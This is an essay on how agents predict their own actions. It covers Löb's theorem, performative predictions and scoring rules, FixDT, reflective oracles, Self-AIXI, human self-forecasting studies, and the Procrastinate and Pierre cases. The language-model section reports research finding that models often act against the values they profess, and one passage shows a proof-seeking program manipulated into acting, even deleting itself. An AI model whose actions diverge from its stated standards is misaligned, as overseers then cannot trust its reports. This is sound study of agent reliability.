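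*Formulas of arithmetic that behave like decision agents* (Nisan 2012) works out a similar case in detail, for an agent that has two options and uses a diagonal step. If Peano arithmetic remains consistent when we add an axiom stating that it is consistent, the agent never takes an option because of the diagonal step. In a simple choice, it takes the option with the higher utility, though Peano arithmetic can't prove that it does.

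An agent with a finite search is easier to predict. Anyone can run its code and write down every step, which gives a proof in S itself of what the agent does. But the proof is too long for the agent to find before it acts, as with the program that needs the 1,000th prime.

The observer's proof about Slepnev's agent is close to the argument from norms to action. The agent's norms favor 1,000,000 over 1,000, and its code makes it take the action with the highest proved value. The agent can prove both facts too. But the observer also assumes that S proves nothing false, which S can't prove about itself, and this assumption lets her conclude that the agent will take one box.

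## What if the prediction changes the decision?

Suppose the van hirer has paid for her van, and the evening before the move she tells three friends how likely she thinks she is to load it. None of them wants to come if she won't load it, so if she says 70%, each friend has a 70% chance of coming, whatever the other two do. She loads the van if at least two friends come, and otherwise she doesn't.

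Let p be the probability she announces and f(p) the chance that she then loads the van. All three friends come with probability p³, and exactly two come with probability 3p²(1 − p). Adding these gives:

f(p) = 3p² − 2p³

If she announces 0.7, the chance that she loads the van is 0.784, so her prediction is too low. To be right, she needs a fixed point, which is a prediction that remains correct after she and her friends have responded to it. The fixed points are the solutions of f(p) = p, which we can rearrange as p(2p − 1)(p − 1) = 0, so they are 0, 0.5 and 1.

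The middle one is unstable. Suppose she plans to announce 0.6, works out that the chance would then be about 0.65, and changes her announcement to match. If she keeps correcting it this way, she gets 0.72, 0.80, 0.90, 0.97 and then almost exactly 1. If she starts at 0.4, she falls to 0 just as fast.

Being accurate doesn't tell her which fixed point to choose. If she says she certainly won't load the van, nobody comes and she is right, but she would also be right if she said she certainly will, because then everybody comes. The heating program never has this problem, because it switches on the boiler no matter what it predicts. One reply in the discussion of *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points* suggests that a "self-fulfilling prophecy" should perhaps require at least two possible fixed points, since nobody makes the sun rise by predicting it.

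### Rewarding accuracy

A reward for accuracy may not lead the van hirer to the better choice. A scoring rule gives a forecaster a score that depends on her forecast and on what happens. The rule is proper if reporting her real credence gives her the best expected score, as long as the forecast doesn't affect the outcome. One proper rule, the Brier score, gives a penalty equal to the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where loading the van counts as 1 and not loading it as 0. A forecast of 0.5 gets a penalty of 0.25 whatever she does, while a forecast of 0 or 1 gets none if she does as she predicted. This gives her a reason to avoid 0.5, but she gets the same score for wasting the van as for making a move worth £200.

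Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) point out in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* that with two outcomes, the fixed point with the best score is always the highest or the lowest. A scoring rule that treated the outcomes unequally could break the tie between 0 and 1, but the result would not depend on what the move is worth to her.

Their main result is that the best-scoring forecast often isn't a fixed point at all. Suppose the friends pay less attention to her, so that the chance she loads the van is 0.525 + 0.25p. The only fixed point is now 0.7. Compare it with an announcement of 0.8:

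| Announcement | Chance she loads the van | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.210 |
| 0.8 | 0.725 | 0.725 × 0.2² + 0.275 × 0.8² = 0.205 |

She does better by announcing a number she knows is too high. Exaggerating makes her a little less accurate, but it makes the outcome more predictable, which matters more to her here.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that cases like this exist for every proper rule that makes an honest report the only best one. If the rule is smooth and the world's response is a smooth function drawn at random under fairly mild conditions, a best report strictly between 0 and 1 is almost never a fixed point. With two outcomes and a known limit on the forecaster's influence, some rules can make the error as small as desired, but they must make accuracy matter enormously more at some probabilities than at others. With three outcomes,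 no proper rule can make the error arbitrarily small.

The van hirer could avoid the circle by making a conditional forecast, such as "If at least two friends come, I will load the van", which is true whatever she announces. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) show in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* that conditioning on suitable facts between the forecast and the outcome guarantees that a correct forecast exists. They also prove that the usual proper scoring rules still fail to elicit that forecast.

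Another approach is to treat the chance as given while improving the forecast, then update the chance and repeat. The van hirer did this when she corrected 0.6 to 0.65. Oesterheld and colleagues show that several procedures of this kind lead to fixed points under suitable conditions, and that where the forecaster starts can determine which one she reaches. They think such procedures could make an AI forecaster safer, because it wouldn't choose between fixed points to serve a goal. The van hirer does have a goal, though, and starting at 0.4 could lead her to waste £60 on a van.

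### Doing whatever you predict

If an agent acts with exactly the probability it predicts, then f(p) = p, and every number from 0 to 1 is a fixed point. The agent's predictions are always correct, but only because its probability of acting follows whatever it predicts.

Other people can exploit an agent that does whatever it predicts. Suppose a program can take a 5-dollar or a 10-dollar bill, and its designer wants its predictions to come true. She adds a rule that when anyone names an action, the program searches for a proof that it will take that action, and takes it if it finds one. A stranger says "You will take the 5." The formal system can prove from the program's code that if this statement has a proof, the program will find it and take the 5. By Löb's theorem, the statement therefore has a proof, and if the program searches for long enough, it finds the proof and takes the 5.

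If the stranger had named the 10, the program would have taken it. If he had said "You will delete yourself", the program would have proved that and done it. The agent with the spurious proof at least compared values for the two bills, but this program compares nothing, because its rule is to do what it knows it will do. It should instead look for the action its norms favor.

The philosopher David Velleman sees a similar freedom in ordinary intentions, where it seems much less alarming. In "Epistemic Freedom" (1989), as Holton explains in *Free Will XV*, Velleman treats an intention as a belief that you will do something as a result of having that belief. Nadia could believe that she will drive her brother to the airport, or that she will stay at home. The two beliefs are inconsistent, but whichever she adopts will come true because she adopts it. She can therefore affirm either one correctly,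 and Velleman thinks this helps explain why we regard ourselves as free.

This freedom covers only the fixed points. Believing that she will flap her arms and fly to the airport won't make it true for Nadia. Ending up with a true belief is also different from believing something because it is true. If she looks out of the window and sees rain, the weather determines what she believes. She has no such fact about Saturday to go on until she adopts one of the two beliefs.

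*Varieties of Epistemic Freedom* favors the explanation that we seem free when we deliberate partly because our evidence leaves open how we will decide. But not knowing how we will decide doesn't give us the freedom Velleman describes. Before the prime-number program does its calculation, it doesn't know whether it will go left or right, but only one of the two predictions it could make can come true. Nadia can make either of her predictions come true, so she still needs a way to choose between them.

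### Letting norms choose the prediction

If several predictions would each come true if an agent believed them, the obvious way for the agent to choose among them is by its norms. Demski's *FixDT*, short for fixed-point decision theory, turns this into a general rule for making decisions. It starts from stories in which magic works only for people who believe in it. In Harry Potter, for example, you can walk through a wall to a hidden railway platform only if you believe you can. If you want to get through, it seems you should believe you can. But an agent that starts with a fixed credence about the wall can't choose a different one.

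Demski's agent starts instead with a view of how the world responds to its credences, which is a function like f. It then has to satisfy two constraints:

- The epistemic constraint: its credences must be a fixed point of that function.
- The instrumental constraint: among the fixed points, it must choose the one with the highest expected utility.

The epistemic constraint allows the van hirer a credence of 0, 0.5 or 1 that she will load the van. She has already paid for it, so these credences are worth £0, £100 and £200 to her. By the instrumental constraint, she should be certain that she will load it. She tells her friends so, they all come, and she loads the van.

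This reverses the direction of the four-premise argument, in which the agent first works out what it should do, and its prediction follows because it complies. In FixDT, the agent uses its norms to choose a prediction, and the prediction produces the action. Demski imagines wiring a robot's motor directly to the robot's credence that the motor will turn on. The robot then needs no separate step to choose an action, because "the decision lives inside the computation of probabilities." Compliance depends on the wiring between the credence and the motor.

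The epistemic constraint keeps this from becoming ordinary wishful thinking. The van hirer can't adopt a credence of 0.9, because her chance of loading the van would then be 0.972. If the function has only one fixed point, she can't use her norms to choose between credences, so she is just making a prediction.

*On decision-prediction fixed points* reaches a similar view informally, with the example of self-confidence. People who think they can improve work at it and become more competent, and people who think they can't don't try, so both beliefs come true. The post concludes that people should choose their most productive beliefs and that anyone who predicts herself well enough should be free of weakness of will. A commenter objects that you can know exactly what you will do and still wish you would do something else. The van hirer's fixed point at 0 supports this objection, because she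 could correctly predict that she will stay in bed and regret it.

### When no prediction seems to fit

A FixDT agent can't satisfy the epistemic constraint unless there is a fixed point. *FixDT* gives the example of a statement X that is true exactly when the agent's credence in X is below 0.5. If the credence is below 0.5, X is true and the credence should be 1. If it is 0.5 or more, X is false and the credence should be 0. No credence is a fixed point, just as no probability works for Bob, who defies every one the machine shows him.

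Demski therefore requires the function to be continuous, meaning that it has no sudden jumps. For a single probability, f(p) can't be below p at p = 0 or above p at p = 1. If f has no jumps, it must therefore have a fixed point, where f(p) = p, somewhere from 0 to 1. For example, if f stays at 1 until p reaches 0.49, falls steadily to 0 at 0.51, and stays there, the fixed point is 0.5. Brouwer's fixed point theorem covers agents with credences about many things at once.

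Such a function only approximates what X says, so the agent is slightly wrong about how X responds to its credence. Demski defends this on the grounds that the function represents how the agent forms its beliefs, so continuity can be a limit on its self-knowledge. This defense is reasonable for an agent that can't measure its own credences exactly, but it doesn't give a correct prediction for someone who does react suddenly at 50%.

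Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, solve the problem by giving the programs less information. Their oracle answers questions about programs that return 0 or 1, including programs that consult the oracle themselves. Given a program and a probability p, it answers as follows:

- If the program returns 1 with probability greater than p, the oracle answers 1.
- If the probability is less than p, it answers 0.
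- If the probability is exactly p, it may answer at random.

Consider a program that queries the oracle about whether it will return 1 with probability greater than 0.5, and then returns the opposite of the answer. If the oracle always gave the same answer, whether 1 or 0, the program would always return the opposite and the answer would be wrong. But if the oracle answers 1 half the time, the program returns 1 with probability exactly 0.5, and in that case the oracle is allowed to answer at random. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that one oracle can handle all such programs at once.

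This works because the oracle never reveals the probability. Bob reads "50%" and can react to that exact number, whereas the program only gets a 0 or a 1. A small change in the oracle's probabilities therefore makes only a small change in the program's behaviour.

An agent can use this oracle to decide. Suppose action 0 pays $20 and action 1 pays $15, with utilities of 1 and 0.75. The agent asks about a program that returns 1 with this probability:

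(utility of action 1 − utility of action 0 + 1) / 2 = (0.75 − 1 + 1) / 2 = 0.375

The agent asks whether the result is above 0.5. The answer is 0, so it takes action 0 and gets $20. It never has to prove what it will do. If the actions are equally good, the probability is 0.5 and either answer is acceptable.

The same method works when the environment contains other agents. In matching pennies, two players each choose heads or tails, and one wins if the choices match while the other wins if they differ. If both could foresee each other's definite choice, the loser would always switch. With a reflective oracle, each chooses heads half the time. Fallenstein and colleagues show that agents of this kind always play a Nash equilibrium, in which no player could do better by changing only their own strategy. They also show that for every such equilibrium, some reflective oracle leads the players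 to it. If a game has a good equilibrium and a bad one, the oracle determines which one the players reach, much as the van hirer's starting point determined the result of her correction procedure.

No ordinary program can correctly answer every question put to the oracle. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) notes that for some reflective oracles, a program can make a series of guesses that approach the right probabilities. It also notes that the players must all use the same oracle, and that this assumption is hard to justify.

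### Learning what you control

So far the van hirer has known exactly how her friends respond. In practice, she would have to learn this, and she sees only who comes and whether she loads the van, not the probability that she would load it. This makes Demski pessimistic about FixDT.

Suppose she gives half her confidence to the true function, 3p² − 2p³, and half to a rival, p/2, under which she loads the van half as often as she predicts. The average of the two has only one fixed point, at 0. She announces 0, nobody comes, and she stays in bed. Both functions equal 0 when p is 0, so she learns nothing about which is right. However many times she moves house, she never finds out that announcing 1 would also have been correct.

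Demski thinks an agent may still be able to learn a stable fixed point if its predictions get close to one. If the van hirer predicts 0.9, she will load the van about 97% of the time, so her experience will support hypotheses that raise her prediction. Near an unstable fixed point, experience moves her prediction away from it. But a stable fixed point can be much worse than an unstable one. For example, if an engineer wired a robot's motor so that only a prediction of 0.5 was stable, the robot couldn't learn to turn the motor reliably on or off.

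One remedy comes from active inference, a theory in which agents act by fulfilling predictions that are biased towards success. The motor could shift the robot's probabilities towards better outcomes before acting on them. Demski objects that the motor would then need information about which outcomes are better, and so might as well make the whole decision.

A reviewer of *FixDT* doesn't see why being restricted to stable fixed points is so bad. The reviewer describes an agent that watches two switches. It controls one through its predictions, the other is as random as a fair coin, and at first it doesn't know which is which. If the fixed points are stable, the switch it controls will follow its predictions and the other won't. The agent gradually becomes confident about which switch it controls, and can then put that switch where it wants by choosing the right prediction. This is only a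 sketch, but it shows that an agent can learn what it controls in at least some simple cases. The argument doesn't help the van hirer who is already stuck at 0, which is also a stable fixed point.

### Learning to predict your own actions

An agent can also learn about itself by watching what it does. Work on this usually starts from AIXI, Marcus Hutter's idealised agent. AIXI considers every computable environment it might be in, gives simpler ones more weight, and searches all its possible future actions for the best plan. Because it plans every later action, it doesn't have to predict what it will do.

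Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Predictive Universal AI*, replace most of this planning with self-prediction. Their agent, Self-AIXI, treats its own policy, the rule by which it responds to its history, as something to learn. It works like this:

1. It assigns a credence to each of many policies it might be following.
2. For each action it could take now, it calculates the expected reward if its later actions follow those credences.
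3. It takes the action with the highest expected reward.
4. It observes what it did and what happened, and updates its credences about both itself and its environment.

Self-AIXI chooses its present action by comparing rewards and uses its predictions only for later actions, so it may not do what it predicted. The van hirer chose the same way when she used 200p − 60 to decide whether to hire the van. By Self-AIXI's own estimate, the action it takes is at least as good as the average of the actions it predicted. Its credences then adjust to this better behaviour, so its predictions improve along with its decisions.

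Catt and colleagues prove that Self-AIXI's expected performance eventually matches AIXI's, under two main assumptions. First, Self-AIXI's actual policy must be among the policies it considers. Second, it must be "sensible off-policy". Roughly, the expected loss from its imperfect later choices can't be much larger after actions it doesn't take than after those it does. They conjecture that Self-AIXI meets this second assumption except in some exotic cases.

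The second assumption could fail for an agent that never hires a van because it doubts that it would load one, like the van hirer with too low a credence. If it would have loaded the van, its prediction is wrong, but it never finds out. *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) likewise says that Self-AIXI has to explore enough to learn about the world.

Self-AIXI is incomputable, like AIXI, so Catt and colleagues also compared practical approximations of the two. The self-predicting version did better in three test environments and equally well in two others.

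Self-AIXI has separate credences about its policy and its environment. An agent in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) instead has credences about whole universes, including itself, so what it learns about itself can also be evidence about other agents.

This matters when an agent plays the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself. The agent defects if it treats the copy's choice as independent of its own, but cooperates if it predicts both choices together, because it then expects the copy to make the same choice. A FixDT agent could also choose a fixed point at which both players probably cooperate. Demski doubts this is much of an advance, because he knows of no proof that agents can learn to cooperate on this basis.

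Meulemans and colleagues do prove that agents' predictions of what happens converge on the right probabilities, even though the other agents are also learning, if each agent gives some positive credence to the universe it is actually in. Game theorists call this condition a grain of truth. The agents' behaviour then comes close to a "subjective embedded equilibrium", in which each agent does what is best according to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how its choices are related to other agents' choices. This is a weaker result than cooperation, and an agent may still be wrong about what would follow from actions it never takes, such as hiring the van.

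It is hard to guarantee a grain of truth because each agent's policy depends on which policies it considers for the other. Suppose agent 1's policy isn't on agent 2's list of possibilities. We can add it, but this may change how agent 2 behaves. Agent 2's new policy may then be missing from agent 1's list, and adding it may change how agent 1 behaves. We need a list that already contains the policies agents would follow if they used it, which is a fixed point for sets of hypotheses. Earlier work built such lists with reflective oracles. Meulemans and colleagues instead define a Reflective Universal Inductor, an ideal predictor that can reason about universes whose inhabitants use the same predictor. They prove that one exists, and that agents using it can have a grain of truth while considering every computable universe.

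*A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) takes a simpler approach. Its agent, AIQI, learns to predict directly how much reward will follow each action, without simulating its environment or planning ahead, and usually takes the action with the highest prediction. It still faces the grain-of-truth problem, but it explores by sometimes choosing an action at random. If it did this 2% of the time, and its options were to hire a van or not, it would hire one at least 1% of the time, however unpromising that looked. It could then discover that it does load the van the next morning.

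## What if the agent will not do what it should?

The van hirer assumes that she will do what she should when she infers, from the fact that she should load the van, that she will. Psychologists have compared many such forecasts with what people later did, and on average people expect far too much of themselves. Someone who knows this has to choose whether to plan for what she should do later or for what she probably will do.

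### Good intentions

People tend to think they are more likely than their peers to do something generous. They can't all be right, but they might be thinking too well of themselves or too badly of everyone else. Epley and Dunning (2000), in *Feeling "holier than thou"*, tried to find out which. Before a charity sale of daffodils, Epley asked students whether they would buy one and how many of their classmates would. According to *science behind holier than thou* (2010), a web article that quotes Dunning, he asked about 250 students a month ahead, and the researchers returned a couple of days after the sale to ask who had bought one. Dunning (2013), in *The paradox of knowing*, gives the results, along with those of two similar studies:

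| | Said they would | Expected of others | Did it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy a daffodil for charity | 83% | 56% | 43% |
| Cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma | 84% | 64% | 61% |
| Vote in a US presidential election | 90% | 67% | 61% |

In the voting study, the students who made forecasts about others had read a few facts about a particular person, such as how interested she was in the election. In all three studies, people were better at forecasting others than themselves.

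At most 43 out of every 83 students who said they would buy a daffodil did so, or about 52%, and that assumes every buyer had said she would. A student who reasoned "I should buy one, so I will" should therefore have had a credence of at most about 0.5 that she would.

Forecasts that are too high overall still separate the people who will act from those who won't, but not especially well. In one of the voting studies, people's forecasts of their own voting had a correlation of 0.51 with whether they voted, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Forecasts by strangers who knew five facts about them had a correlation of 0.48. Sheeran and Webb (2016), in *The Intention–Behavior Gap*, report a similar correlation between intentions and later behaviour, 0.53 across 422 studies. Squaring it gives 0.28, so intentions account for a little over a quarter of the variation in what people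 do.

These studies don't test compliance alone. A student who didn't buy a daffodil may have forgotten, but she may also have been ill on the day, or have decided to give to another charity instead, in which case stability failed. Some students may have said they would buy one without thinking that they ought to. This hardly matters to the van hirer, who loses £60 whichever premise fails.

In another experiment that Dunning describes, a research assistant spills a box of jigsaw pieces in front of either one person or a group of three. Students estimated that they would be about 90% likely to help in both situations. They expected 72% of other people to help when alone, but only 50% in a group. When the researchers ran the experiment, 50% helped when alone and 23% in a group. The students understood that people are less helpful in a group, but did not apply this to themselves.

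Dunning thinks this happens because we attribute our own actions to our intentions, but other people's actions partly to their circumstances. Hampshire and Hart thought a person properly takes much the same attitude towards her own future. That attitude may be right for making a decision, but it produces worse forecasts than looking at what other people do. If Nadia has a default entitlement to rely on her own agency, figures like these give her a reason to be less confident, even if she has never broken a promise to her brother.

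Not everyone makes this error. *Do Collectivists Know Themselves Better Than Individualists?* (Balcetis, Dunning and Miller, 2008) reports three studies, on sharing a reward, giving money and avoiding rudeness. People from individualist cultures overestimated how well they would behave, while people from collectivist cultures were generally more accurate. In one study, children at a summer school on Mallorca predicted how many sweets they would give to other children, and a week later the researchers asked them to do it. Children from countries such as Britain gave far fewer than they had predicted, but those from countries such as Spain gave about as many as they had said they would.

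### Strong reasons and weak forecasts

Koehler and Poon (2006) proposed that people forecast their behaviour by checking how strongly they intend to do it now, and then adjust too little for everything else. *On the psychology of self-prediction* (Poon, Koehler and Buehler, 2014) describes an earlier experiment in which university students said about two weeks in advance how likely they were to give blood at a campus clinic. Their forecasts closely followed the strength of their intentions. Only 20% gave blood, and the chance of giving rose much less with intention than the forecasts implied.

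In another experiment, people estimated how likely they were to take part in a later online survey for a student's project. Some learned that their help was crucial to the project, and others only that it would be useful. Those who thought it was crucial had stronger intentions and made higher forecasts, but this had little effect on how many took part. A reminder just before the survey barely changed people's forecasts but substantially increased the number who took part.

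Poon and colleagues tested whether people predict their own actions more accurately when asked to think about what could go wrong. Shoppers leaving a hardware store with supplies for a home or gardening project estimated the chance that they would finish it within 30 days. Some first had to consider possible obstacles, such as running out of paint, and other demands on their time. The researchers collected 211 forecasts and later learned the outcome for 130 of them. In a telephone survey, another 266 people made forecasts about a project they hadn't started yet and reported back afterwards.

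In these studies and a third one, thinking about obstacles didn't correct the optimism. People didn't seem to be playing down the obstacles either, since they rated them about the same beforehand as afterwards. Poon and colleagues conclude that people can acknowledge that circumstances matter and still put too much weight on what they intend now.

This is a particular problem for norm-based self-prediction, because a better reason to act usually strengthens a person's intention. Suppose Nadia learns that her brother's flight is the last one before a family wedding. Her credence that she will get up might rise from 0.6 to 0.95, while the real chance rises from 0.6 to 0.7. She was right to care more about getting up, but checking whether her alarm clock works would have told her more about whether she will get up on Saturday.

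### When a forecast improves behaviour

Asking people for a forecast can also change what they do. In *On the Self-Erasing Nature of Errors of Prediction*, Sherman (1980) asked people in Indiana whether they would agree, if asked, to spend three hours collecting money for the American Cancer Society, and 49% said yes. When the request later came, 31% of those who had made a forecast agreed, compared with 4% of people who hadn't.

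The 49% forecast was too high, so it wasn't a fixed point, but behaviour came much closer to it than it would have if Sherman hadn't asked for a forecast. He called such errors self-erasing because making a forecast moves behaviour towards it.

Later research found a much weaker effect. *The impact of asking intention or self-prediction questions on subsequent behavior* (Wood, Conner and colleagues, 2015) combined 116 published tests of whether asking people to state their intentions or predict their behavior changes what they do. The average effect was 0.24 standard deviations. An effect of this size would raise the share of people who act from 50% to about 60%, or from 4% to about 6%. In Sherman's experiment, the share was 4% among people who weren't asked and 31% among those who were. Even 0.24 may be too high, because researchers publish successful experiments more often than failures.

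Wood and colleagues found larger effects for behaviour that people consider desirable. They found little support for several proposed explanations, including cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of acting against one's own words. So telling her brother that she will drive him may help Nadia get out of bed, but nobody is sure why it would, and she shouldn't rely on it.

The effect also complicates the other evidence. To measure how well intentions predict behaviour, a researcher has to ask people what they intend. Yamaguchi reanalyses Sherman's data in *反応性の問題と予測妥当性の自己発生*, a paper on how asking a question can change what it measures, and points out that being asked may itself lead people to act as they said they would. This would make their intentions look like better predictors than if nobody had asked. The correlation of 0.53 may therefore overstate how well intentions predict behaviour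 in people who never tell anyone their plans.

### Language models

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are easier to test, because a researcher can ask a model what it would do and then put it in that situation many times. In *Looking Inward*, Binder and colleagues (2024) trained models to predict features of their own answers, such as whether an answer would favor a short-term or a long-term option. A model predicted its own answers better than another model did, even when the other model had been trained on records of the first one's behaviour. Its predictions also stayed accurate after the researchers deliberately changed its behaviour. But this worked only on simple tasks, and newer models have replaced the ones tested.

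A model that can predict its answers may still not act on the standards it professes. *Large Language Models Often Say One Thing and Do Another* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) paired questions about a model's opinions and values with questions that asked it to choose an action in a matching situation. The answers often disagreed. Training a model to give different opinions had weak and unpredictable effects on its choices, and vice versa. Because the choices were also answers to written questions, the test measures whether a model's answers are consistent, which isn't quite the same as whether it does what it says it should.

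### Professor Procrastinate

An outsider who expects the van hirer to stay in bed can decline to help her on moving day, but the van hirer has to work out what to do with the same prediction about herself. Philosophers usually discuss this problem with an example from Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter's *Oughts, Options, and Actualism* (1986). An editor invites Professor Procrastinate, the best person for the job, to review a book. He has time to write the review, but if he accepts, he will keep putting it off and never write it. If he declines, someone less qualified will write an adequate one.

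Suppose a review by Procrastinate is worth 10, a review by someone else is worth 6, and no review is worth 0. Possibilists hold that he should accept, because the best thing he can do is accept and write the review, and only his own later choices would prevent him from writing it. Actualists hold that he should decline, because what matters is what would actually happen if he accepted, and he would not write the review.

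Each answer has a drawback. If the professor follows the possibilist's advice and accepts, the editor gets no review. The actualist's advice excuses him, because he is lazy, from a duty that a more diligent colleague would have. Some actualists soften this by saying that Procrastinate ought to accept and write the review, even though he ought not to accept. They mean that the whole plan is the best one available, but that accepting without writing the review would turn out badly. Philosophers have found the choice difficult. White lists Holly Goldman, for example, as defending actualism in a 1976 paper and possibilism in a 1978 paper.

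The disagreement affects how an agent can use its norms to predict itself. On the possibilist view, Procrastinate can work out, without forecasting his behaviour, that he should accept and write the review. But if he then infers that he will write it, he will be wrong. On the actualist view, he must forecast what he would do later before he can work out what he should do now. Once he concludes that he should decline, he may be able to predict quite safely that he will, even though he is unreliable about writing reviews, because declining takes one short email.

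White points out that actualists and possibilists have mostly argued about what someone objectively ought to do, regardless of what she knows. He asks what she ought to do given evidence that she may fail. If Procrastinate gives himself a probability p of writing the review, accepting has an expected value of 10p, so by this measure he should accept only if p is above 0.6.

### Managing yourself

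White describes the situations in which this problem is clearest with four conditions:

1. The best course of action open to you has several steps, spread over time.
2. Completing it is up to you.
3. Taking the first step and then giving up is worse than never starting.
4. You accept all of this, or have good reason to.

White uses "up to you" to mean that no outside obstacle or compulsion will stop you and that you know how to do each step. You may be able to pronounce every sound in a German compliment, but giving it to a German cook isn't one of your options if you don't know which sounds make it up. The van hirer's situation meets all four conditions, since hiring the van and loading it is best, hiring it and staying in bed is worst, and she knows both facts.

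White's main example is a phone call on Mother's Day. It would be best to call your mother and be kind. But from experience you expect that, once she asks about your love life, you will say something cruel. White thinks you may reasonably send an email instead, which is colder than a kind call but better than a cruel one. He argues that we have a responsibility to manage our faults, and that we can't manage them without predicting when they will show.

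Marušić would object that if you predict you will be cruel to your mother on the phone, you treat what you say to her as if someone else were going to decide it. White replies that you are only denying that you can settle the matter now, because you expect any resolution you make this morning to be gone ten minutes into the call. You can believe this and still accept that you will choose your words during the call and be to blame for them.

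A prediction of failure can also look like an excuse. If someone says you ought to save a drowning child, "But I'm not going to" is no answer. White agrees, but he thinks this shows only that your present unwillingness can't cancel a present duty. What you would do at some other time may still be relevant. The person beside the water could simply save the child, whereas you can't settle this morning what you will say this afternoon.

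An agent who expects to fail still has reasons to act. White imagines a criminal called Green, who is standing outside a police station and thinks that if he goes in to confess, he will probably turn round and leave without saying a word. Suppose confessing has a value of 100, walking in and out again has a value of −5, and he has only a 10% chance of confessing if he goes in. Going in still has an expected value of 0.1 × 100 − 0.9 × 5 = 5.5, so confessing is important enough that he should try despite the low chance of success.

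### Pierre and the secret

If expected value were all that mattered, an agent could use her faults to justify almost anything she was tempted to do. White's example is Pierre, whose friend has told him an embarrassing secret. Pierre is bad at keeping secrets and will almost certainly let this one out eventually. So he decides to reveal it tonight, when it will make him popular with the people he is talking to.

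Suppose keeping the secret for good is worth 10, revealing it tonight is worth 2 for the popularity, and letting it slip later is worth 0. If Pierre has a 10% chance of keeping it, trying is worth only 1, so by this calculation he should reveal it tonight. White thinks this is clearly wrong, and not because Pierre is selfish, since it would be just as wrong for him to reveal the secret to cheer up someone who needed a laugh. A dieter makes the same mistake if he eats a cheesy pizza at lunch because he won't stick to his diet anyway.

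White restricts which reasons can count in favor of a second-best option. A reason can't count if it also favors that option over the best course, because the reasons for the best course already outweigh it, even if the agent expects not to take that course. Pierre's popularity is such a reason. It favors telling tonight over telling later, but also over never telling, and his duty to his friend already outweighs it. Sparing your mother's feelings can count in favor of the email, because a kind call would spare them too.

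White calls this an anti-opportunism constraint. An agent who predicts her own failure can use that prediction to limit the damage, but she can't use it to gain something she would have to give up if she were going to behave well. If we leave out the 2 for popularity, telling tonight is worth 0 and trying to keep the secret is worth 1, so Pierre should try.

White also describes a version of Pierre who is permitted to tell the secret. This Pierre expects that if he doesn't tell it now, he will blurt it out later, when it would do far more damage to his friend's reputation. Suppose telling now is still worth 0, but blurting it out later is worth −20. With a 10% chance of keeping the secret, trying to keep it is worth 0.1 × 10 − 0.9 × 20 = −17, which is worse than telling now. The constraint lets him count the protection of his friend's reputation because it is also a reason for never telling.

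Both versions of Pierre plan to betray a friend because they expect to do so anyway, and only their reasons differ. Hieronymi suspects that we also judge them differently because the Pierre who fears worse damage seems to have planned ahead, while the one who wants to be popular seems to be giving in to temptation and making up an argument for it on the spot.

The van hirer shows that the constraint depends on how we describe a reason. She wants to decline the van because she will probably stay in bed and waste £60. But saving £60 also favors declining over hiring the van and loading it, since she pays whether or not she loads it. On a strict reading of the constraint, she may not count the saving and should hire the van however unlikely she is to get up, which can't be right. White could answer that the main objection to hiring a van and not using it is the waste, which loading it would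 avoid. Pierre can't defend himself in the same way by saying that he wants to avoid a pointless betrayal because, as White points out, the main thing wrong with a pointless betrayal is that it is a betrayal.

This answer seems right in both cases, but it requires judging what is mainly wrong with the worst outcome, which can't be determined from the numbers alone. White also notes that the constraint would rule nothing out if all reasons came from a single value, such as total happiness. A program that records only one overall score for each outcome couldn't apply the constraint, because the score wouldn't show how much of Pierre's 2 came from popularity and how much from kindness.

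The constraint doesn't cover everything that seems wrong with planning for failure. White's example is Patty, who is giving up smoking and keeps a nearly full packet because it would cost her $10 to replace if she relapsed. Saving money doesn't conflict with giving up for good, so the constraint allows it. But White calls throwing out the cigarettes an agency-supporting act, one that makes it easier for her to do what she should. If it raises her chance of success by only one percentage point, and success is worth more than $1,000 to her, then throwing them out already has the higher expected value. White is inclined to think that she should care more about succeeding than about saving money if she fails, and not only because of the expected gain. He isn't sure that this amounts to a separate rule. He sees much less wrong with her keeping an expensive ashtray, which wouldn't tempt her to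 smoke.

### Two views of one future

Hieronymi calls cases like these unhappy. Your evidence and your reasons for acting lead to incompatible views of the future. Procrastinate's record suggests that he won't finish the review, while his reasons for acting support the view that he will. He resembles a detective with strong evidence both that the butler is guilty and that he is innocent. The detective can suspend judgment for as long as he likes, but Procrastinate can put off his decision only for a while, because eventually the editor will either have a review or not.

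On Hieronymi's account, there is nothing wrong with using a prediction about yourself in deciding what to do, as the happy cases show. The trouble in an unhappy case is that you expect to make a decision you already think is bad. You can't count on your future self, so you have to plan around her as you would around an unreliable colleague. Hieronymi regards this as ordinary weakness of will. It need not involve what Sartre called bad faith, in which someone pretends that a prediction has made the decision for her, or that she will stick to a decision made now without further effort. Pierre doesn't pretend either, even when he tells the secret to impress people.

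Hieronymi also puts White's constraint differently. White thinks Pierre's mistake is to treat a flaw in his character as an opportunity, while Hieronymi thinks it lies in the reasons he acts on. Pierre believes that popularity would be a poor reason for telling the secret next month, yet he tells it tonight to be popular. Hieronymi thinks that even when you settle for second best, you should reason from the values you would want to act on if you could rely on yourself. Her version has the advantage of requiring only that Pierre's reasons be consistent, not that he have the right attitude to his own character, which is hard to check.

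She and Marušić disagree about how you may use evidence of your own weakness. He would use it only for planning, as a sign that the action will be difficult, while she thinks you may also use it to predict what you will do. She also thinks "difficult" is often the wrong description. Suppose you believe you should let your child cry for a few minutes at bedtime, but know that you will go in. Staying in your chair might be the easiest plan if you could count on yourself to do it, but it is a bad plan because you will change your mind.

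Marušić can reply that you don't have to accept the forecast others would make from your record, so the two views of your future need never conflict. Hieronymi accepts this for some cases, but she thinks the evidence may convince you anyway. She admits that she may then still have to solve his original problem of how you can sincerely promise to do something you expect not to do.

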